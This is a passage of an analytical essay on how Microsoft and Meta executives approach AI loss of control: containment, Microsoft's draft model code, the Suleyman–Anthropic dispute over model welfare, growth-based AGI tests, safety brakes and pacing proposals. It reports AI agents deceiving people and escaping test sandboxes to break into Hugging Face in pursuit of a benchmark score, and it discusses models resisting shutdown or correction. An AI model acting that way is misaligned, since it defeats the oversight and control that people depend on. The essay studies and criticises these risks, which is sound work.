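The main objection is that c depends on how capable the model is. A system far more capable than the people containing it might find a flaw in their software that they had missed, or persuade one of them to let it out. If c rises to 90%, the chance of escape is 9%, and containment barely reduces the risk. Nearly all the remaining safety would have to come from alignment, which aims to reduce m.

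Stricter isolation would help only up to a point, because people build such systems to use their output. Doctors have to act on the diagnoses, and engineers have to run the code. A misaligned system could therefore do harm through its answers without leaving its computer, especially if nobody understood the answers well enough to check them.

Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, questioned on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether it makes sense to speak of controlling a superintelligence. He added that anyone who could control one would become enormously powerful. Suleyman told the BBC in December 2025 that "if we can't control it, it isn't going to be on our side", according to The Independent's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman warns against ‘uncontrollable’ AI*. He may be right, but an AI that Microsoft can control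 serves Microsoft, and everyone else would still have to trust the company, so Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power applies here.

Suleyman could answer that he does not intend to guard a system like the one in the objection, because humanist superintelligence is supposed to lack the broad abilities and independence that would make c so high. He also told Bloomberg that containment and alignment were both necessary, and his short definition in *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025) requires AI to be controllable and aligned.

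This is a reasonable defence as long as Microsoft keeps to those limits. Containment is then the more urgent job for the agents of 2026, some of which escaped from badly built test environments. But if developers later build systems that could defeat any containment, they will need to have solved alignment first, so they cannot put off alignment work until containment is finished.

### Microsoft's code for its own models

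On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI opened a public consultation, in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), on a code of conduct for the models the company builds itself. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Suleyman's staff worked on it for five or six months and that he described it as a constitution of sorts for future models.

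The models must never resist correction or shutdown. They must communicate in ways people can understand and must not hide what they are doing. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, describes further rules. A model must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, no matter who asks. It must stay within the task its operator set and must not expand its own goals. Any AI agents it passes work to must follow rules at least as strict and obey orders to shut down. Microsoft planned to revise the draft after six weeks of consultation and use it to guide development from 2027.

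The rule about other agents is especially useful, because a model that accepts its own shutdown could otherwise leave copies or helpers running. The ban on expanding goals describes bounded autonomy more concretely than the November essay did. The draft also counts any breach as a failure, even if the model finished its task. This addresses a weakness of agents, which sometimes break rules to succeed.

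However, most of the code is about alignment. It describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, and the company will have to train them to do so. By the standard Suleyman set in January, a rule against resisting shutdown is still "asking nicely". It becomes containment only when something outside the model enforces it, such as a permission system the model cannot change or a power switch it cannot reach. Such controls would complement the code, but a model could learn to follow every rule in testing and still break one later.

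### The dispute over Claude

Suleyman's most heated argument of 2026 has been with Anthropic, another company that takes loss of control seriously. He told Dastin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness*, that he shared its focus on managing AI safely. But he thinks Anthropic is undermining that aim by training its chatbot, Claude, to consider that it might be conscious.

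The disagreement goes back to an August 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes. Suleyman wrote that developers should "build AI for people; not to be a digital person", and that an AI should never claim to suffer or to want a life of its own. He worried about machines that merely seem conscious. If enough people felt sorry for such machines, they might demand rights for them and become reluctant to switch them off. People could then lose control of AI even if no AI tried to take it.

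By June 2026, Suleyman was criticising Anthropic by name. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* (2026) reported that he called it "really, really dangerous" to speculate about Claude's consciousness in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses to shape the model's behaviour. On 16 September, he published *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026).

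Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that it does not know whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally, but that the possibility is serious enough to justify caution. Suleyman objects that Anthropic trains Claude on this uncertainty and Claude then repeats it, so what Claude says about itself is no evidence of an inner life. He also thinks that a model trained to imitate an ethical person, with its own values and curiosity about its existence, will behave as if it had a self to protect. Finally, he argues that consciousness probably arises only in living things, which have bodies to keep alive. He also cites the case of Claude Opus 3, an older model that Anthropic interviewed about its preferences when retiring it. The model asked to keep sharing its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a blog.

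Suleyman's most important claim is that a very capable AI that believes it has rights may be impossible to control. The claim does not depend on whether any AI is conscious, because a model that had only learned to act like a wrongly imprisoned person could cause the same trouble as one that felt wrongly imprisoned.

To show the danger, Suleyman asks readers to imagine that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had also believed they were prisoners. By his own account, those agents were pursuing a better benchmark score. They deceived people and broke out without any thought of rights, so the case is better evidence for the danger of ordinary goals than for the danger of beliefs about consciousness. Such beliefs might make an escape more likely, but finding out would take an experiment, such as training two versions of a model that differ only in what they learn about their moral status and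 comparing how often each resists correction.

Anthropic had explained why it studies model welfare before Suleyman published his essay. Its *Exploring model welfare* cites a report by experts, including the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought that AI systems might soon be conscious and able to act independently, and that such systems might deserve moral consideration. Anthropic says this research is part of developing AI responsibly.

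The constitution also addresses several of his points. Anthropic writes that it does not treat Claude's reports about its consciousness as evidence, because training influences them. Anthropic could train Claude to confidently deny being a moral patient, but it does not think the evidence supports such confidence. When Claude's priorities conflict, Anthropic wants it to generally put human oversight first, even ahead of its other ethical judgements. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist shutdown.

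This largely answers the charge of circular reasoning, at least against Anthropic itself. Users may still take Claude's words at face value, which was Suleyman's original worry. He particularly dislikes that the constitution invites Claude to act as a "conscientious objector", a term he calls "deeply loaded" (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). The phrase does suggest a person with a conscience. But Microsoft's draft code also requires its models to refuse some requests, and both companies tell their models not to resist being switched off. The companies differ more over how a model should think of itself than over what it should do when people want to stop it.

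Suleyman is less convincing on consciousness than on control. He says flatly that AIs are not conscious, but in the same essay he grants that the science is unsettled and calls consciousness only "very likely" biological. Anthropic's uncertainty seems easier to defend, but it does not settle how to train a model. If talking to Claude about its welfare makes it even slightly harder to control, the harm could be enormous, and Anthropic has to weigh that against the chance of mistreating a being that can suffer.

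Microsoft's financial interests are also a reason to be wary of Suleyman's criticism of Anthropic. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, and in June 2026 Suleyman said Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays for Anthropic's models, Constantin reported. However, he had made much of the same argument the year before without naming Anthropic.

The two sides still disagreed in December. Anthropic had changed its usage policy in October to ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Asked on a podcast whether Microsoft would ever protect its models' feelings in a similar way, Suleyman replied, "No. Not while I'm around", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

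### How far he still dismisses the risk

Suleyman is no longer dismissive about loss of control. As guest editor of the BBC's *Today* programme in December 2025, he said that anyone who was not a little afraid was not paying attention, and that fear was "healthy and necessary", The National (2025) reported. In a BBC interview the next month, he warned that AI without the right safeguards could grow powerful enough to overwhelm humanity, according to the summary of *Mustafa Suleyman, Artificial Intelligence pioneer*. He also called himself "deeply techno-optimistic" in that interview.

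According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic*, he went further in September 2026, telling *Today* that companies should not design AI that can set its own goals and acquire money or assets. He said they would be "seeding a new silicon species" that might compete with people for resources. His warning is close to the instrumental convergence argument, which Stuart Russell put to Yann LeCun in 2019 and which is one of the standard accounts of how AI could lead to extinction. Three years before giving this warning, Suleyman had called talk of existential risk a distraction.

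He still rejects the language of doom. In the November 2025 essay he dismissed "binaries of boom and doom", and in September 2026 he also dismissed Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction. His reason seems partly practical, since people who expect either paradise or ruin may see little point in the slow work of building safeguards. Estimates like Hubinger's are also very uncertain.

Suleyman has promised to abandon any system with the potential to escape human control, and Microsoft cannot apply that promise without some estimate of how likely a given system is to do so. The estimate must be definite enough for someone at Microsoft to decide that a model is too dangerous to continue developing, even while colleagues argue that it probably isn't, but it need not be a precise probability of extinction.

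## Satya Nadella and Brad Smith on AGI as growth and manageable risk

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive and Mustafa Suleyman's boss, has proposed judging AI more by how fast it makes the economy grow than by its dangers. He doesn't deny that AI could go wrong, but he usually treats this as a problem that engineers, customers and courts already know how to handle. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has described regulation that would fit this view. Their approach suits AI that companies sell and people use, but it would help much less if an AI became dangerous inside the laboratory that built it.

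### The 10% test

In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella called AI companies' announcements that they had reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. Since people compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, he wanted to see similar growth.

An economy that grows at a rate g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so a few percentage points make a large difference:

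| Yearly growth | Years to double | Size after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.5 times |
| 5% | 14 | 2.7 times |
| 7% | 10 | 3.9 times |
| 10% | 7 | 6.7 times |

Nadella also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for rich countries, so his test is looser than the headline figure suggests. Even so, AI could match the growth of the Industrial Revolution and fail his test, because economic historians usually put Britain's growth in the early nineteenth century at about 2% a year.

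Patel pointed out that 10% growth in a $100 trillion world economy would be worth an extra $10 trillion a year, and asked why Microsoft was then spending $80 billion on AI and not $800 billion. Nadella replied that supply and demand eventually have to match. He said customers will keep paying for AI only if it makes them more productive, and he expected the biggest winners to be the industries that use AI, not the technology companies. He repeated the growth measure at an investors' meeting a month later, according to Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision*. In June 2026 he said on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork that if the economy grows by only 2%, the whole AI bet is lost, according to IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉：AGI并非终点，无脑烧钱撑不起AI未来* (2026).

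The reasoning is sound, but AI spending could pay off with much less growth than 10%. Microsoft is spending $190 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and earns $37 billion a year from AI, according to the Miami Herald. If AI raised world growth from 2% to 2.5%, annual output after five years would be about $2.7 trillion higher than at 2% growth. If AI companies together collected a tenth of this, they would take in $270 billion a year. That might satisfy Microsoft's shareholders, though probably not those of every company now building data centres. A single company could also profit without any extra growth, by taking customers from its rivals.

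### What growth would miss

Growth has advantages as a measure of AI. Labs choose which benchmarks to publish and can train their models to do well on them, but no lab can do much to change a country's growth figures, which government statisticians calculate by methods they settled long before ChatGPT. Growth also depends on what people receive, so a model that beats every doctor in an exam doesn't raise it if no hospital uses the model.

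That last advantage is a weakness for anyone who wants to know what AI can do. Nadella himself expects adoption to be slow. He told Patel that Microsoft once made its forecasts by passing around faxes and memos, until somebody emailed a spreadsheet. The technology helped only after people changed how they worked, and he thinks offices will have to change for AI too. At Davos in January 2026, he said that without "a new production function", or a new way of turning work and capital into output, "you really will be stuck" (Angelo, 2026).

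Nadella's test measures how quickly people adopt an AI as much as how powerful it is. In an economy that already grows at 2% a year, an AI might raise output by half once everyone was using it properly. It would pass the test if adoption took five years, because growth would rise to about 10.6% a year, but fail if adoption took 20 years, because growth would reach only about 4.1%.

People can misuse AI before offices reorganise around it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when the world economy was growing at far less than 10%. Economic growth is therefore a poor warning sign, because dangerous abilities can appear years before growth picks up.

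Nadella's test is even worse at accounting for rare disasters. If AI brought 10% annual growth and a 1% chance each year of human extinction, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving 20 years, and the growth figures for those years would look excellent. Even including the extinction risk in the average would lower expected growth only from 10% to 8.9%. The test is a good reply to a company that claims to have transformed the world, but it cannot reassure people who fear what AI might do.

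### Why Nadella doubts AGI

Patel ended the interview by asking whether AI would ever automate everything a person can do at a computer. Nadella objected that cognitive labour "is not a static thing", because people find new work when machines take over the old. If an AI sorted his email, he said, he would spend his time on the few drafts that needed his judgment. If AI learned to do that as well, he would move on to a third task.

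Patel brought up horses, which cars replaced almost completely even though horses are still better on some terrain. Nadella answered that people have valued this kind of office work for only about 200 years and are capable of much else. IT之家 reported that by June 2026 he acknowledged AI's great progress in tasks such as programming but did not think it would be humanity's last invention.

This is a reasonable argument about jobs, but it has little bearing on catastrophe, which depends on what an AI can do, not on whether people still have useful work. An AI that could do all the computer work of 2025 would be able to hack at an expert level, and people finding new occupations would not make it safer.

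In his 2017 book, Nadella suggested that people might be "birthing a new species" whose intelligence had no upper limit. When Patel quoted the line to him in 2025, Nadella said that trust had to come before any claim that large.

### What AGI meant in the OpenAI contract

Nadella had a financial reason to distrust announcements of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

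OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That definition leaves room for dispute over which work counts and how to measure it. According to a December 2024 report that Willison cites, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2023 on a threshold that was easier to measure, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

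That was a far lower bar than Nadella's. OpenAI could have earned $100 billion, about 0.1% of one year's world output, without any visible change in growth. The definition also didn't measure danger, because a model's profits don't show whether it could, for example, shut down a power grid.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide until October 2025 when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. When Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones in February 2025, such a declaration could have seriously harmed Microsoft. His argument is still good, since nobody should judge a claim they stand to profit from, but that applied to Microsoft as well as to OpenAI.

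On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced new terms that lifted the ban on Microsoft pursuing AGI by itself and required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

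One remaining restriction limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it developed AGI with OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared that AGI had been reached. The limit was far above what companies then needed to train their leading models. Suleyman later said in Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job* that the crucial change was the freedom to pursue superintelligence independently.

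The companies revised the deal again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*. Willison concluded from those words that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

### Courts and sandboxes

Nadella also told Patel that the law would hold back powerful AI before any technical limit did. Unlike people, an AI cannot own property or be sued. So nobody can deploy one unless some person or company takes responsibility for it, and he thought no society would let people excuse themselves by blaming the AI. He allowed that an AI "takeoff", in which AI rapidly improves itself beyond human control, "may be a real problem", but he thought the courts would have to deal with it first.

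Patel objected that one of the world's many societies might have more permissive laws. Nadella replied that the world already deals with cybercriminals and rogue states and does not simply tolerate them.

Liability probably will restrain a bank that wants to let an agent move its customers' money. It does less to restrain the takeoff Nadella mentioned, because a lab could use AI to improve AI on its own computers without deploying it to customers who could sue. Courts also tend to act after the harm. And if the law slows deployment as much as he expects, it will slow growth too, while the models inside the labs keep improving. The growth test would then miss powerful AI because of the same liability that reassures him.

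Nadella also said Microsoft should set aside computing power for alignment and monitor AI while it runs, as it already monitors other software for cyberattacks. He preferred to use AI where people could limit its scope. He had made a similar point in February 2023, when he told CBS that companies should first use AI for work that people understand well and can take over if something goes wrong, according to Fortune (2023).

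Nadella told Patel that before letting an agent work for weeks inside a large company, he might want a guarantee that it would stay in its sandbox. Patel pointed out that AI systems could already search the web. Nadella answered that people could still control what an AI did with the results, for instance by deciding where any code it wrote could run. He had identified the right safeguard 17 months before OpenAI's sandboxes failed to contain its agents.

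### Safety brakes and licences

Brad Smith had already proposed a way to put such controls into law. In *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), a blueprint that Microsoft published on 25 May 2023, he called for "safety brakes" on AI that runs critical infrastructure. Examples include electrical grids, water systems and traffic networks, and the brakes would let people quickly take back control, Fortune (2023) reported. The scheme has four parts:

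1. The government decides which AI systems are risky enough to need brakes, as TheWrap's *Microsoft President Answers the Question ‘How Do We Best Govern AI?’* quotes Smith saying.
2. The law requires operators to design the brakes into those systems.
3. Operators test the brakes regularly, and the government makes sure that they do.
4. The systems run only in licensed data centres, which can also apply the brakes.

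Smith compared these with the brakes on lifts, school buses and high-speed trains.

He also wanted the government to license the most powerful models themselves. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* lists this proposal among the blueprint's five main points. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous abilities, have outside experts test the model before release and keep monitoring it afterwards. Cloud companies would have to know who their customers were, much as banks do. Microsoft also asked for protection from antitrust law so that leading labs could work together on safety research. That protection would be useful to the labs that discussed a common slowdown in 2026.

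Smith presented regulation as a way to get more people to use AI. Smith (2023) told a Senate committee in September that accountability would help people manage the risks, and that AI could then spread more widely. He said that countries that adopt a new technology quickly often do better than the countries that invent it, and gave the printing press as an example. This is close to Nadella's thinking about growth, except that Smith saw safety rules as helping to produce it.

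In November 2023, Smith told reporters in London that there was no chance of AGI within the next 12 months and that it would take years, if not many decades. But he added that the time to work on safety was now.

This approach would have governments regulate AI much as they regulate trains or power stations, by licensing the operator, inspecting the machinery and requiring a way to stop it. It has much to recommend it. Politicians could adopt it without first agreeing on what AGI is or when it will arrive, and regulators who understand power grids already exist. Licensing would also bind Microsoft, and it would require more of AI companies than the customer pressure and lawsuits that Mark Zuckerberg relies on. Companies that could afford to comply might welcome a rule that kept smaller rivals out, but that is a reason to design the licences carefully rather than reject them.

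The brakes are less useful against an AI that nobody meant to put in charge of anything. They would stop a faulty system that a power company had installed, but not an agent that broke into the company from outside. Licensing would have to deal with such agents, but checks on finished models would come too late for any that escape during testing. Smith's requirement to give notice before training would at least let the regulator know where to look.

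Lifts also tend to fail one at a time, whereas if a thousand substations ran on the same model, one fault could affect all of them at once. The brakes would then help only if there were enough engineers to run the substations by hand. Unlike a lift, a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goal might also try to disable its own brake, which is why Suleyman has put so much emphasis on controls that a model cannot reach.

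Regulators usually learn from experience, and those in transport learned much of what they know from accidents. If Smith was right that AGI could be decades away, they would have time to learn about AI in the same way, but if it is only a few years away, they would have to get the most important rules right before the first serious accident. Smith never explained how to do that, though testing for dangerous abilities before release is a good start.

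### Nadella since the summer of 2026

On 13 September 2026, as the heads of other AI companies argued about slowing down, Nadella posted his statement that superintelligence must stay under human control. IANS's *AI not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity* (2026) reports that in the same post he supported "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right and "embedded evaluators", independent testers who would work inside AI companies. He also wanted to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". These goals are compatible if labs take more time over their strongest new models while everyone else adopts existing ones faster.

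虎嗅网's *微软开始强调“人类控制权* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, argues that Nadella was more interested in control than in slowing down. He wanted companies to keep control of their own data and knowledge, and to be able to change AI suppliers. Microsoft sells products that provide this kind of control, which is different from the ability to shut down a superintelligence.

Two days later he said on the All-In podcast that when an agent hacks into a system to complete its task, that behavior is a bug. If a database had a bug that lost data, its makers would have to stop and fix it, and he said AI labs should do the same. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026) reports that he also called for continuous, auditable monitoring of agents and for tests by independent outsiders. He thought people should not treat AI as human or mysterious.

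The comparison makes the danger sound routine, but the remedy is strict. Few people at AI companies have said so plainly that a lab should halt when its agents misbehave. But the remedy depends on someone being able to find the bug, and Nadella admitted in the same interview that AI is still an experimental science and that people do not fully understand how to build intelligence.

He went further in an interview that Semafor published on 21 October, saying that bigger models had worked far better than he had imagined in 2018 but that "alignment seems elusive", according to Quasim (2026), *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*. If a serious fault in a model's goals counts as a bug, and nobody yet knows how to fix such faults reliably, his rule about databases could require a very long stop, though he has not drawn that conclusion in public.

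His answer in October was to put controls outside the model. He compared advanced AI to an employee who has access to a company's secrets and could misuse it, and wanted companies to monitor their models, use more than one of them and make them more transparent. But companies survive dishonest employees this way partly because employees differ from one another and usually cannot outwit the entire security department. Several models trained on similar data might miss the same problem.

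Nadella also criticized his own industry. "I think we are way too self-obsessed", he said in September, arguing that ordinary people wanted to see the benefits of AI (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*).

In November Nadella told journalists at a Microsoft conference that he was now "AGI-pilled", slang for someone convinced that AGI will change everything, though he was referring to the economy. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), which reproduces a report from The Verge, quotes his fear that one model could learn every business and leave only one company in existence. He said such a model "can take over the government", but did not make clear whether its owners would be in charge, which would be the concentration of power that Zuckerberg warns about, or the model itself, which would be a loss of control.

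He had been much calmer in February 2025. He told Patel then that no single company was likely to win, because business customers insist on several suppliers, open-source models would keep closed ones in check, and governments would not "sit around" if AI became that powerful. In both years, though, he said that democracy could not survive if all the income went to owners of capital and none to workers.

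Nadella's growth test would not detect workers getting poorer while the economy grows. Workers now receive about 60% of income. If the economy grew 10% a year for seven years while their share fell to 30%, output would nearly double and workers would be slightly poorer.

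## Executives at Meta and Microsoft who have warned of catastrophe

Five days after Brad Smith published Microsoft's plan for safety brakes in May 2023, two of his most senior colleagues signed a much starker warning, about human extinction. No leader at Meta signed it. By the end of 2026, some of the strongest warnings from either company were coming from the people who run Meta's AI research. Mark Zuckerberg complained that same year about all the talk of doom.

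### The extinction statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single 22-word sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz, its chief scientific officer. Mustafa Suleyman signed as chief executive of Inflection AI, ten months before he joined Microsoft. Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft but had left its board by then, also signed. A longer list from the center adds a security adviser and a data scientist at Microsoft.

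The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that "leaders from Meta have not signed". Of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for neural networks, only Yann LeCun had not signed (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). At least two Meta employees did sign, a research scientist and a director of marketing science, but neither ran the company's AI work.

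A signature on such a short statement is weak evidence of how worried someone is. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, so Scott could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely and wanting Microsoft to build AI faster. But nobody could consistently sign it and agree with LeCun, who called such fears "preposterously ridiculous" two weeks later.

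Horvitz has since studied one way AI could lead to catastrophe. In October 2025 he and his colleagues reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite known toxins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed them. They tested this on computers, without making any toxins, and helped the suppliers fix the software before publishing the results. After the fix, about 3% of the designs most likely to work still got through. In June 2026 Horvitz also warned that the window for understanding AI was narrowing. Suleyman's later warnings have mostly been about AI that people cannot control.

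### Wang's plan for deterrence

Alexandr Wang was writing about loss of control before he joined Meta. In March 2025, when he ran Scale AI, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The three argue that countries will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it, which could be a catastrophe for every country. Those countries could spy on the project and sabotage it by corrupting its training runs or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres.

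Wang and his co-authors call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it can deter countries from racing for sole control. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

The threat of sabotage may deter less well than nuclear weapons do. A country that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, whereas a country that loses an AI project may lose little else. Suppose that the project costs $100 billion and that sole control of superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion. If rivals have a probability d of stopping it, the project is still a good bet as long as

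(1 − d) × $10 trillion > d × $100 billion

which is true until d reaches about 99%. Rivals would have to be almost certain of noticing the project and disabling it, and an AI that was improving itself quickly would give them less time to do either. Fear of a wider war would add to the deterrent, though, and sabotage could stop a project even if the threat of it had not.

Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay also relies on a balance of power, but he worries that America will lose its lead if its labs delay their releases. Wang, by contrast, argued in 2025 that an American bid to get far enough ahead to dominate would invite an attack.

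### What AI companies' employees asked for in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

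They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they were worried about how the technology was advancing but did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with help from a third party.

Three of the signatories hold senior AI posts at Meta: Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist; Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research; and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk. Song also signed the 2023 statement, as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. So Meta and Microsoft have each hired someone who had already warned publicly about extinction.

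| Signatory | Post when signing | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin Scott | Chief technology officer, Microsoft | May 2023 |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | May 2023 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive, Inflection AI | May 2023 |
| Dawn Song | Professor, UC Berkeley | May 2023 |
| Dawn Song | Vice president of AI research, Meta | July 2026 |
| Shengjia Zhao | Chief scientist, Meta AI | July 2026 |
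| Summer Yue | Director of alignment and risk, Meta | July 2026 |

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the list from its first day, when it had 1,134 names. Anthropic accounted for 533 of them, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The other 18 came from all other companies combined, including Microsoft, where Ben Bariach signed. Microsoft's near-absence may reflect whom the organisers approached as much as what its staff think. Meta's 62 signatories are a tiny share of its tens of thousands of employees, but most of those employees do not build AI, and several of the signatories test Meta's models for dangerous abilities.

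One signatory, Michael Tontchev, leads work on Meta's platform for safety evaluations. He expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and compared facing a rogue one to playing chess against a superintelligence: "You will just lose." Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely but the risk of catastrophic ones was high enough to take seriously. Like all the signatories, both were speaking for themselves in their comments.

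Song made the most careful case for the statement. She called deliberate pacing heavy-handed and potentially extreme, and said it might never be needed and could do more harm than good if designed badly. But if it is needed, she wrote, "it cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis". She wanted any scheme to be international, because no single lab or country can slow the field while everyone else is racing. She also wanted it to depend on rigorous measurements of risk, since arbitrary thresholds could hold back innovation and still miss the real dangers.

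Much of the difficulty is in checking that everyone is keeping to an agreement. Suppose that a lab would gain 10 by carrying on undetected while its rivals slowed down, but would lose 30 if it were caught. It would then have a reason to keep its word only if the chance of getting caught were above one in four. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but the same chips can answer customers' questions and help to train a more powerful model, so inspectors would also need a way to tell what the chips were doing without seeing the lab's secrets or its customers' data. Outsiders would need the same tools to check whether a lab was giving most of its computing power to customers, as Zuckerberg wants.

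On the day the statement came out, Zuckerberg posted that preaching doom and centralising regulation was the more dangerous course, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The signatories wrote that competition puts every company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. ABC News reported that in September Zuckerberg took the opposite view, that each lab can keep to a safe pace by itself.

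Yet his own plan needs something like what Song proposed. In the August essay he wanted labs to coordinate if a self-improving system showed signs of harmful behaviour. They would have to agree, perhaps within days, on what counted as a sign, how far to slow down and how to check on one another. Even if he is right that no slowdown is needed now, his plan would be more credible if labs worked this out beforehand, as Song advised.

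Other critics thought the signatories had been too mild. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi supports the statement but reproduces a line-by-line critique by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares objected to the opening, where the signatories say that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he wrote, they would close it at once, not talk about better commutes. He has a point about the wording, since the statement never mentions extinction. But thezvi thinks it went about as far as it could without losing important signatures. The vagueness probably also made it easier for people like Zhao and Song to sign while working for Zuckerberg.

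### Wang's posts of November 2026

Wang gave a blunter warning on 22 November 2026, reacting to news that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had with Claude's help proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. "Superintelligence is arriving", Wang wrote on X, and AI models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. He thought the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", according to Lichtenberg.

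According to Giella, Wang doubted that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained" recursive self-improvement and wrote that it was "equally hard" to imagine people controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter and more capable than they are in every field. Wang also said that what humanity does over the next year will matter a great deal.

He was misleading when he called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. The two may differ that much in intellectual difficulty, but physicists have understood the basic design of a bomb since the 1940s. The main obstacle for most would-be builders is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which an AI can't do by proving theorems.

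Experiments could slow down AI research in a similar way. Suppose that 60% of the time it takes is thinking and programming, and the other 40% is waiting for experiments to run. If AI made the first part 100 times faster, research as a whole would speed up by a factor of only

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/100) ≈ 2.5

If AI also learned to get the same results from a quarter of the experiments, the factor would be about 9.4. People might keep up with the first of these, but keeping up with the second would be much harder. A lot therefore depends on how quickly AI overcomes the obstacles Wang lists.

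Wang also attacked what he called "lazy thinking" in the AI industry, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. He wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. When Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, responded by calling on elected officials to stop the labs, Wang replied that his warning was not unique and that "this path is not inevitable".

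Wang has said both that superintelligence is arriving and that it is lazy to think it inevitable. These claims are consistent if he means that it will arrive unless people change course. As head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, he is one of the few people who could change course, but he was vague about what Meta would do differently.

### Where Wang and Zuckerberg agree

Wang and Zuckerberg both think a self-improving AI could escape human control, and both want labs to use most of their computing power to serve people. They are also impatient with colleagues who expect a terrible future but keep building it. Zuckerberg wrote in August that he did not understand why anyone who believed AI would end much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future".

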